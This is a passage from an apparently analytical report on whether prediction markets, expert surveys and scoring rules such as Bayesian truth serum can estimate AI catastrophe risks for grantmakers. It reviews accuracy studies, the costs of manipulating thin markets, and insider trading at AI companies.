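The terms of such a bet reveal little about the borrower's beliefs. Suppose Yudkowsky could instead have borrowed $100 for 13 years at 2% above inflation. Yudkowsky would owe $129 on the loan if the world survived, compared with $200 on the bet, and would repay neither if it ended. The loan is therefore cheaper however likely the end of the world is. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who would otherwise pay more than about 5.5% above inflation to borrow. The lender must also believe that someone who expects the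 world to end will save enough to repay.

Ordinary loans reveal even less about people's beliefs. Someone who expects extinction within ten years could take out a 30-year loan and spend the money now. But they may decline because they don't want to spend more, would rather fund safety research, or might be wrong and have to repay.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for the beliefs of investors as a whole in interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect either to die or to become much richer. When savings fall, interest rates rise. In a simple version of the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

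r = ρ + h + θg

where ρ measures impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is economic growth per person, and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 1.5%, the interest rate is 2.5% with no risk of extinction. A yearly extinction risk of 3% would raise it to 5.5%, but so would an increase in growth to 4.5%.

In 2023 Chow and colleagues argued that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting AI to bring either disaster or great prosperity within 30 years. The low rates are useful evidence of what investors expected at the time, as long as they had thought about AI and were acting on their beliefs. A later rise in rates would be harder to interpret, because more borrowing by governments and companies can also raise them. Interest rates also can't show whether investors expect disaster or prosperity, or which AI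 risk deserves the next grant.

### Earlier events that can settle

When the main question can't settle in time, organisers can ask about earlier events that would change people's minds about it. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). From the interviews they produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views of AI risk, then measured how informative each was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

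Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, but would raise it to 30% if an AI system copied itself outside its developer's control before 2028, and lower it to 5% if none did. To be consistent, the expert must give such an escape a 20% chance. A market can check the 20% within two years, but it can't check the 30% or the 5%, which are the expert's estimates of the risk of catastrophe with and without an escape. An expert could therefore predict every escape correctly and still misjudge how much an escape changes that risk.

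An organiser can also settle a question with a later opinion instead of an event. Manifold's question about researchers' future estimates does this, and so does a question that Metaculus (2018) opened on whether its forecasters will still predict a global catastrophic risk from AI in 2040. In late 2024 the forecast was 85%, based on 145 forecasters. The later opinion is a sensible target because the later forecasters will know more. But if they inherit a mistake from today's forecasters, today's forecasters will be scored as correct.

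### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organiser divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person gives a probability and earns more the closer it is to the other group's median. If both groups expect each other to work hard on the question, the best way to predict the other group's median is usually to estimate the probability from the evidence.

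In a 2021 study, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. People scored this way forecast about as accurately as people scored on actual outcomes. This supports using the method on questions that never settle, although those questions may be harder in ways the test didn't cover.

The method's main weakness is shared errors. Suppose both groups have read an influential report that puts a risk at 20%, and one forecaster has good evidence that it is 5%. If the other group hasn't seen the evidence, the forecaster will score best by answering about 20%. The method therefore discourages forecasters from revealing the information a funder would most want. The two groups could also agree in advance to answer 50% to everything, and all their members would get perfect scores.

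### Bayesian truth serum

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each participant chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each one. The score of a participant who chooses answer k is

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of people who choose answer j, y_j is the share this participant predicted, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers, weighted by α, which the organiser chooses.

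Suppose a survey asks whether a risk is above or below 1%. Everyone predicts that 20% will say "above", but 30% do. The first term is ln(30/20), or 0.41, for those who said "above" and ln(70/80), or −0.13, for the rest. With α at 1, the second term is −0.03 for everyone, since they all made the same slightly wrong prediction.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who has seen worrying test results will guess that other experts have seen them too, and so will expect "above" to be more common than most people predict. Answering honestly therefore gives the highest expected score. In theory, this works for large groups whose members start from the same background beliefs and expect the others to be honest.

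Some experiments support the truth serum. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. Of those offered donations to charity that depended on their truth serum scores, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because few people would falsely confess to fraud. Ray Weaver and Prelec also found that the method made people less likely to claim that they recognised things that didn't exist. Both studies asked people about themselves, whereas an expert who honestly estimates the risk of an AI disaster can still be wrong.

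### Trout's fees for AI developers

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using Bayesian truth serum to charge AI developers for risks that private insurers can't cover. The government would insure developers and charge them a fee for each training run above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own systems.

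For example, if the experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster from a training run at 0.1%, the fee would be $100 million. The survey's organisers would publish the questions, so a developer would know which risks to reduce to lower its fee. Developers could also reveal how dangerous their systems are without exposing the technical details.

Developers would have an obvious reason to understate the risk. If the fee depended on the average of 100 answers, a developer who answered zero instead of 0.1% would save $1 million. If five developers did so, each would save $5 million. Trout suggests making the truth serum payments large enough to outweigh such savings, or leaving a developer's answer out when calculating its own fee. The second option would remove the reason to understate the risk, but developers could then raise their rivals' fees by exaggerating it. Trout sees this as useful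 because it would make agreements between developers harder to keep, though it would not make their answers honest.

Groups could also exploit the scoring by colluding. Suppose everyone expects 5% of the answers to be in the lowest category, and 20 of the 100 participants secretly agree to choose it. The answer is then four times as common as predicted, and with α at 1 each of the 20 earns about 1.25 points for lying. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward people who report it, and ensure that most participants were independent experts. Trout would also bar participants from running their own surveys shortly beforehand, because they might copy the results instead of using what they know.

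None of these defences deals with a mistake that most of the experts share. If nearly all the experts overlook a way an AI system could cause a disaster, the fee will be too low, and developers will have no financial reason to look for that danger. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The fees would rank risks by expected harm, using the government's judgement of how bad each disaster would be. They would not show where a grant would do the most good. Trout proposes spending the fees on safety research, with developers choosing projects and the government matching their contributions through quadratic funding. Because the developers would all be paying fees for the same risks, they would have a reason to support research that lowers those fees, but much less reason to support research that might uncover a new risk and raise them.

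## How markets and expert panels have compared in tests

A prediction market takes more work to run than a survey, so a funder needs to know whether its prices are more accurate than the same experts' survey answers. In tests on questions with clear outcomes, markets usually beat a plain average of survey answers by a small margin, but more careful ways of combining the answers can close the gap.

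### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score.

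The choice of accuracy measure can affect whether markets or surveys seem to do better, because market prices are often more extreme than survey averages. Absolute error, the difference between the forecast and the outcome, can reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an error of 0.42 if they report 70% and only 0.30 if they report 100%. The Brier score squares the difference, and lower scores are better, so it rewards reporting what one believes. The same person expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

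A fair test also has to compare markets and panels on the same questions, with the same people and on the same dates. Some questions are easier than others, people who choose to trade may know more than people who answer surveys, and a forecast made a week later can draw on an extra week of news.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

When researchers repeat published psychology and economics experiments with new participants, they fail to get the original result about half the time. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) had other researchers forecast whether 44 psychology studies would replicate, before the new results came in. The forecasters first gave a probability for each study in a survey, then received $100 each to trade in prediction markets for two weeks. An average of 27 people traded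 on each study.

If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market was right for 29 of the 41 studies with results, or 71%. The average survey answer was right for 23 of 40, or 58%.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these results with those of three similar projects. The table adds a fifth project, from *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026). All five compare surveys and markets that used the same participants.

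| Findings repeated | Number | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, from three leading journals | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 11 |
| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Social science from *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Well-known work on social psychology and decisions | 28 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 131 | 93 (71%) | 86 (66%) |

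The markets did better in two projects and tied in three. A gap of seven findings out of 131 could easily be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues found a clearer difference in absolute error, which averaged 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys. But that measure favours extreme forecasts, and the market prices were further from 50% than the survey forecasts. When they rounded each survey answer to "yes" or "no" and used the share of "yes" answers as the forecast, the surveys' error fell to 0.39, almost the same as the markets'.

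The market's advantage also appears small when measured by Brier score. Chandrashekar and colleagues report scores of 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey, a difference that chance could explain. The market's absolute error was more clearly lower than the survey's.

The order of the tasks makes even this small gap hard to interpret. Participants always took the survey first, then had up to two weeks to read more and watch each other's trades. Some of the market's advantage may therefore come from extra time and shared information, which a second survey round could also provide. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest the order could also have the opposite effect, because people who know they are about to trade might answer the survey more carefully than usual. They recommend randomising the order.

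Markets did not correct a mistake that most traders shared. In the first four projects, only 49% of findings replicated, but the average market price implied 63% and the average survey answer was 61%. Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50% replicated, while about a third of the others failed to replicate.

Dreber and colleagues also tried giving more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert, but this reduced the survey's accuracy from 58% to 50%, no better than chance. The 272-expert Delphi study also relied on experts' own judgement of which risks they knew about. Cooke's method avoids this problem because it weights experts by their accuracy on test questions.

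### A market against discussion groups

Most of these studies compared markets with surveys whose participants never discussed their answers, so they don't show how a market would compare with a well-run panel. The SCORE programme came closer to making that comparison. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes it as a project of 865 researchers, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, to find better ways of judging published research.

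*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) used 37 independent replications to test two ways of predicting whether social science papers would replicate. One team paid people to answer surveys and trade in prediction markets. Another, called repliCATS, had groups discuss each paper in a structured way and then combined their forecasts mathematically. The two approaches covered 3,000 papers.

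The market's median accuracy was 73% and the groups' was 68%, a difference of about two papers out of 37. They tied on another measure: given one random paper that replicated and one that didn't, each method had a 76% chance of giving the higher forecast to the one that replicated. Each team had different people, so even a larger difference might have come from the participants. On this evidence, a funder who can already get experts to discuss a question properly would gain little accuracy by having them trade.

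### Markets that choose, and markets that predict a panel

Funders would use forecasts to make decisions, which can distort the forecasts. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested a market used this way in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. The 162 researchers who traded on 41 online experiments knew that the organisers would repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 at random.

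The two random choices gave people a reason to trade on studies in the middle, where they otherwise had no chance of being paid. The organisers also scaled up the winnings to make up for the low odds of selection. With two places for 17 studies, that means multiplying by 8.5.

Ten of the 12 studies with the highest market prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. A survey would probably have selected many of the same studies, because its average answers correlated with the prices at 0.90. The survey's Brier score was 0.202 and the market's was 0.188, again a difference that could be due to chance.

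This shows that traders can give useful forecasts when a decision depends on prices. Grantmaking is a harder case, though, because a safety grant is meant to change the outcome that traders are betting on, whereas repeating an experiment doesn't change whether the original finding was true.

Markets can also predict a panel's verdict. In a 2015 study, Marcus Munafò and colleagues described a market on how 33 UK chemistry departments would do in the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment in which expert panels grade universities' research. The prices broadly matched the panels' results. A market like this might give a funder a cheap early estimate of what a slow and expensive panel will decide. But it can't show whether the panel is right, because traders make money by predicting the panel's opinion. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's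 answers, has the same limitation.

### Forecasting world events

The largest direct comparison was part of a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, either alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The teams had up to 15 members, and the organisers moved the best forecasters into a separate group after each season (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*), so the results apply to ordinary volunteers.

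Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities in both seasons. The teams beat the market after Atanasov and colleagues gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for typical errors.

Stated probabilities outperformed prices by the most at the start of long-running questions. This may be partly because traders who bet early tie up money they could use elsewhere. This finding is the most relevant to AI risk, where the important questions take a long time to resolve, although the tournament's questions lasted months rather than decades.

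Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared the methods even more closely by having 535 volunteers state a probability each time they placed a trade. This paired each trade with the same person's belief at that moment. The test covered 113 questions, open for an average of 102 days. The table halves the published Brier scores to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

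| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent fifth of the beliefs only | 0.125 |
| The same, with more weight for people with good records | 0.109 |
| The same, moved closer to 0% or 100% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.105 |

The last adjustment replaces an average probability p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. It makes the average more extreme because each person has only some of the evidence. If many people lean the same way for different reasons, together they have a stronger case than any one of them knows.

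The difference in accuracy between the adjusted beliefs and the market price could be due to chance. It is about as large as the difference between assigning the correct answer a 67.6% chance and a 66.3% chance. The average of the two more clearly outperformed the price alone, beating it on 85% of the questions. People's stated beliefs therefore contained information that their trading had not brought into the price.

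This result may overstate how well surveys perform, because the volunteers could see the market price when they stated their beliefs. The adjustments also depended on data from an earlier year of the tournament and on each person's record on settled questions, and a new panel on AI risks would have neither. But discarding old answers closed about 60% of the gap between the plain average and the market price, and a new panel could do that from the start.

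Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares the company's superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters' average score was about 15% lower than Polymarket's (lower is better), and they did better on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it had an interest in the result. Forecasts of the same meeting on neighbouring days are also nearly identical, so the test provides much less evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would.

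### Forecasts about AI

Tests on AI have mostly compared groups of people rather than methods. The best known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks, first alone and then in groups, where they debated and tried to persuade each other (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

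Debate during the tournament hardly narrowed the disagreement about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate as roughly 3%, which leaves out the superforecasters' estimate.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. For example, an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and how worried they were about extinction, so the scores don't show which group to believe about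 that risk.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked a survey's median forecasts of AI models' scores on several tests by the end of 2025. The forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for a test of cybersecurity skills was 20 percentage points too low. The forecast for simple computer tasks, 60%, was also too low. Epoch AI first called it fairly close to the result of 66.3%, but later raised that result to 72.6%.

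Superforecasters underestimated AI progress despite their skill at forecasting other events, which is a reason for a funder not to rely on them alone. Experts gave the olympiad result almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, but they still thought it very unlikely. Forecasts of AI test scores also tend to be wrong together because they all depend on how quickly AI improves, so dozens of these forecasts may provide only a few independent tests of a forecaster.

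More evidence should come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025. The institute regularly asks several hundred experts for forecasts about AI and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. As questions are resolved, the panel will provide individual track records like those that helped improve the combined forecasts in the geopolitical tournament. Because the panel is a survey, it won't show whether the same experts would do better in a market.

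### Why estimates of catastrophe differ so much

The Delphi study's estimates of catastrophe are far higher than the tournament's, even for the same year.

| Group | What counts as a catastrophe | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | The same | 0.35% | 12% |
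| Delphi panel, on dangerous capabilities | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 21.5% | Not asked |

Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold is roughly 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. The Delphi study's financial threshold is lower still, since Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage. The Delphi panel could also count harms that kill nobody, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An expert could therefore give a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the Delphi study and a 0.1% chance in the tournament without contradiction.

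The question format may explain some of the rest. Delphi members spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, and people tend to spread such points too evenly. A member with no opinion might put 20 points on each level, which is close to the panel's highest estimate. Tournament participants gave a separate probability for each event, so they could easily answer 0.01%.

The two studies also summarised the answers differently, with the Delphi study using means and the tournament using medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 80%, the median is 1% but the mean is 8.9%.

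The two studies also differed in their participants, dates and assumptions. On extinction, AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability about eight times the superforecasters', so the choice of participants can greatly change the answer to the same question. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and the Delphi panel answered in late 2025, after three years of rapid progress. Delphi members had to assume that nobody would add new safety measures, while tournament participants could allow for governments and companies reacting to danger.

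The Delphi estimates will be easier to check. The panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Because they overlap, the panel's answers imply a lower chance, but no lower than 21.5%, its estimate for dangerous capabilities. If 2030 ends without any such catastrophe, that will be some evidence that the estimates were too high. The less the risks overlap, the stronger that evidence will be.

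Very small probabilities are much harder to test. Suppose 20 unrelated disasters each have a 3% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 3% for each, and another says 0.4%. There is a 54% chance that none happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better Brier score. It would take about 700 such questions to tell reliably which forecaster was right. Nobody can collect 700 independent results about AI catastrophes, so researchers have to use accuracy on more ordinary questions as a substitute.

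### How much a more accurate forecast is worth

All these tests scored forecasts of observable events. They did not test how well a method trades off different kinds of harm, such as deaths against damage to elections, or how well it estimates the good that another dollar would do. None of them compared a market or an auction with a panel's weights for AI risks, and no well-known trial has done so. Such a trial could score the forecasts behind a ranking but not the value judgements.

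In the invented $10 million example, small forecast errors barely reduce the total value. If the fund overestimated the chance of biological and cyber attacks by a fifth, its whole marginal-value curve for line A would be a fifth too high. It would put about $4.24 million into A instead of $4 million, and the total value would be 73.9 instead of 74. Even if it believed attacks were twice as likely as they are, the total would be 73. Splitting the money in proportion to the panel's severity scores achieved only 65.6. The fund would therefore gain more by estimating marginal value than by replacing a reasonable survey with a slightly more accurate market.

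Larger errors lose more value. Suppose loss of control is a tenth as likely as the fund believes, so the true marginal value of B is a tenth of its estimate. The fund's planned split of $4 million for A and $6 million for B would then produce a value of 36.2, compared with 44.7 for the best split, a loss of about a fifth. AI experts and superforecasters do sometimes disagree by this much, but no test has found a difference nearly as large between a market and a survey of the same people. For these risks, whom a funder asks is likely to affect the grants more than whether those people trade or fill in a survey.

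## Thin prediction markets and manipulation

The markets in those tests mostly had dozens of traders with no reason to want a wrong price. A market on an AI risk may have only a few traders, and some of them may work for organisations that would get more money if the risk looked larger. A market is called thin when it has so few traders or so little money that small trades move the price. A website displays a 7% chance the same way whether ten people or ten thousand produced it, so anyone who plans to use a price should first check how thin the market is.

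### Signs of a thin market

Even a market with many traders can depend on two or three of them. Analysts measure this with the effective number of traders, which is one divided by the sum of the traders' squared shares of market activity. If three accounts post 60%, 30% and 10% of the offers, the effective number is 1/(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) reports this number for the accounts that post offers in 600 Polymarket markets. The median was about 32, but a tenth of the markets had eight or fewer, and the most concentrated had two or three.

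Accounts can also trade with themselves to make a market look busy. Dubach found that such trades made up about 1% of the total in the median market and 22% in the worst. The method used detects only the simplest kinds of self-trading.

A wide gap between the buying and selling prices is easier to spot. In November 2026 Polymarket displayed a 7% chance that Anthropic would be worth $2–2.25 trillion when it went public. That was the midpoint between two prices: a "yes" contract cost 11.1 cents, but an owner could sell one for only about 3.2 cents. A trader who thought the true chance was 4% or 10% could not have made money by correcting the displayed figure.

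This problem is worse for unlikely events. In Dubach's sample, the median gap was about 18% of the price for contracts below 10 cents, compared with 4% for contracts near 50 cents. Most of the markets were about cryptocurrency or sport, and all of them had at least 100 trades in a month, so the gap is probably wider in a typical market on an AI catastrophe.

A price can also be out of date. If nobody has traded for a month, it can't reflect last week's news. Trading on Polymarket is very uneven. *Traders Abandon 63% of Polymarket Contracts to Chase Sports, Election Bets* (2026) reports that just 505 contracts accounted for 47% of its volume.

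The most useful check is how much money it would take to move the price by, say, five percentage points. Most large exchanges show an order book, a list of traders' offers, so anyone can calculate this amount by adding up the offers between the current price and the new one.

### The depth of Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket together traded about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. That figure counts every contract as $1, whatever it cost, so a million contracts bought at 5 cents each add $1 million to the volume, although the buyers paid only $50,000. Sport, politics and cryptocurrency make up about 90% of the volume on both exchanges, leaving about 10% for all other subjects.

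Allium's *1% of wallets generate 65% of prediction market volume* (2026) estimates that about $11,000 could move the price in the median Polymarket market by 2%. Only 30 markets could absorb $1 million or more without moving by more than 2%. Typical Kalshi markets may be even thinner, since *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the median Polymarket market in sport, politics and cryptocurrency had roughly eight times the volume of the median Kalshi market. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that trades on financial events move prices unusually far on both exchanges.

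Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, used trades from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much net buying normally accompanied a five-point price rise. The median was $21,773 overall, $110,183 for sport and $8,144 for technology, the category closest to AI. These figures cover only the 43% of contracts where they could detect a link between buying and the price. The figures also measure money traded, not money lost, because someone who pushes up a price still owns the contracts and can sell them later.

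### What it costs to raise a price

Suppose a fund opens a market on an AI risk with an automatic market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule, and sets the liquidity parameter, b, to $100. The price is 5 cents, and the true chance is 5%. An applicant who wants the risk to look larger buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 20 cents. The formula in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) gives a cost of b × ln(0.95/0.80), or about $17, where 0.95 and 0.80 are one minus the old and new prices. The applicant gets about 156 contracts with a 5% chance of paying $156, so on average they are worth about $8 and the applicant loses about $9.

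In the invented $10 million example, line C (false information) should get nothing. Suppose the fund drew C's marginal-value curve assuming a 5% chance of disaster, and multiplies the curve by four when the price rises to 20 cents. The applicant would then have redirected about $2.6 million to C by spending $17, and the total value of the fund's grants would fall from 74 to 68.5.

The cost of manipulation grows in proportion to b, but so does the sponsor's possible loss.

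| b | Cost of moving the price from 5 to 20 cents | Manipulator's average loss | Most the sponsor can lose, starting from 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $17 | $9 | $69 |
| $1,000 | $172 | $94 | $693 |
| $100,000 | $17,185 | $9,394 | $69,315 |
| $27.4 million | $4.7 million | $2.6 million | $19 million |

In the last row, the manipulator's average loss is as large as the grant money at stake. To make the loss that large with a subsidy alone, the sponsor would have to risk almost twice the whole fund.

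Opposing traders can raise the cost of manipulation without a subsidy. Each time someone returns the price to 5 cents, the applicant must pay another $17 to raise it again. In an order book, the applicant would have to buy every offer below 20 cents. If other traders had offered 50,000 contracts at 10 cents, the applicant would spend $5,000 to buy them and lose $2,500 on average.

However, pushing the price of an unlikely event back down takes more money than pushing it up. A trader who wants to return the price from 20 to 5 cents has to buy 156 "no" contracts for about $139, eight times what the applicant paid, and expects to make $9. If the question takes ten years to settle, that is a return of less than 0.7% a year. This favours people who want to exaggerate a rare risk.

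Manipulators may also want to influence newspaper readers. Ibrahim and Zaki divided the cost of a five-point move by the chance that a news story would quote the market within a week. The result was $0.7–1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists rarely quote the markets that are cheap to move. This protects newspaper readers, but not a fund that has already decided to rely on an obscure market.

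### Whether manipulators attract informed traders

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. If someone pushes the price of a $1 contract on a 5% risk up to 20 cents, anyone who knows the true chance can expect to make up to 15 cents per contract by betting against it. The manipulator's losses become other traders' profits, so more people have a reason to study the question. Their trades may then bring the price closer to the true chance than it would have been without the manipulator.

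Traders can correct a manipulated price only if they can work out the right one and have enough money to act on it. With b at $100, the whole reward for doing so is $9, which won't pay anyone to study AI risk. They also have to recognise the manipulation. A large purchase looks the same whether the buyer wants a grant or has seen a confidential test result, so other traders may reasonably follow it.

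In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter described in 2006, some traders earned more if the price was high. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders expected biased orders and discounted them, and prices stayed as accurate as before. But in 2013 Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter reported that well-funded manipulators could ruin a laboratory market's prices and mislead people who relied on them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that laboratory traders are usually students betting on simple matters, such as the number of balls in an urn.

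### Election markets and large bets

Politicians have long bet on themselves to look more popular. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied such attempts in US election markets of the early twentieth century and found that prices soon returned to about their earlier levels. They also placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election and again found no lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi note that historical cases are hard to interpret because nobody knows how prices would have moved without the manipulation. Fifteen bets are also too few to detect a small lasting effect.

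The shortest-lived effect of manipulation comes from horse racing. The economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Races happen often and settle quickly, so bettors can learn what the odds should be, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

Large traders in recent elections have affected prices for longer. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined trading on the exchange Intrade in the last two weeks before the 2012 US election. One trader had placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost about $4 million. During those weeks, Romney's implied chance of winning was several percentage points higher on Intrade than on other exchanges. The trader may have been trying to help Romney's campaign, or may have misjudged his chances.

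In October 2024 a French trader bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and many people suspected manipulation. The trader had paid for private polls, and won about $85 million. One election is too little evidence to tell whether the polls were good or the trader was lucky, but the case shows how hard it is to tell a manipulator from an informed trader. Tsang and Yang (2026) traced that market's transactions in *The Anatomy of Polymarket* and, according to Dubach's summary, found that a dollar of trading moved the price only about a tenth as much once the market had matured as it had earlier. No market on an AI catastrophe has attracted comparable amounts of money.

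### The Manifold experiment

Rasooly and Rozzi ran the test of market manipulation most relevant to AI risk. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in the first group, lowered it by five in the second, and did nothing in the third. Each price change cost them at most $2 worth of play money, which traders could turn into donations to charity.

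| Time since the trades | Gap between the raised and lowered groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders reversed about a quarter of the effect in the first week and then mostly stopped. More than half of the effect remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi think one reason is that traders learn from prices, so a false price changes what people believe. A five-point move is also small enough to look plausible, whereas a larger one might have attracted attention.

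The effects faded faster in markets with more traders and more activity, and in markets whose question was also on Metaculus. A follow-up experiment with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

These markets were easy to manipulate. They had an average of 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than $2 to move. The experiment therefore shows little about a presidential election market with millions of dollars in it. But Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded questions that would settle after 2025, partly because these might be even easier to manipulate. Questions about AI catastrophes usually settle much later and have few traders, so the Manifold results are a better guide to them than the election markets are.

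### Insiders at AI companies

Employees of AI companies know about products, test results and accidents before the public does. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a 2026 report in Wired, describes an employee who used confidential information on Polymarket and other markets, which OpenAI's policies forbid. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* adds that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales relied on signs such as account age and bet size, which can't prove that a trader had inside information.

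In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with fraud and money laundering. The engineer allegedly made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential data about which people Google users searched for most (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Because the case doesn't involve the usual stock market secrets, such as earnings, Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to check whether their trading rules cover prediction markets.

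Supporters of insider trading argue that it makes prices more accurate. If an employee of an AI company learns that a model has failed a safety test and buys contracts, the price rises before the company comments publicly. A funder who watches the price can act sooner, regardless of who profits. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, prediction markets have courted people with inside information because their bets provide a "signal".

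Some evidence suggests that a few well-informed traders set most prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, in which 3.14% accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The analysis identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information. Even if all of them were among that 3.14%, they would make up less than 4% of the group. A ban on insiders might therefore reduce accuracy less than supporters fear, though insiders may contribute disproportionately to accuracy.

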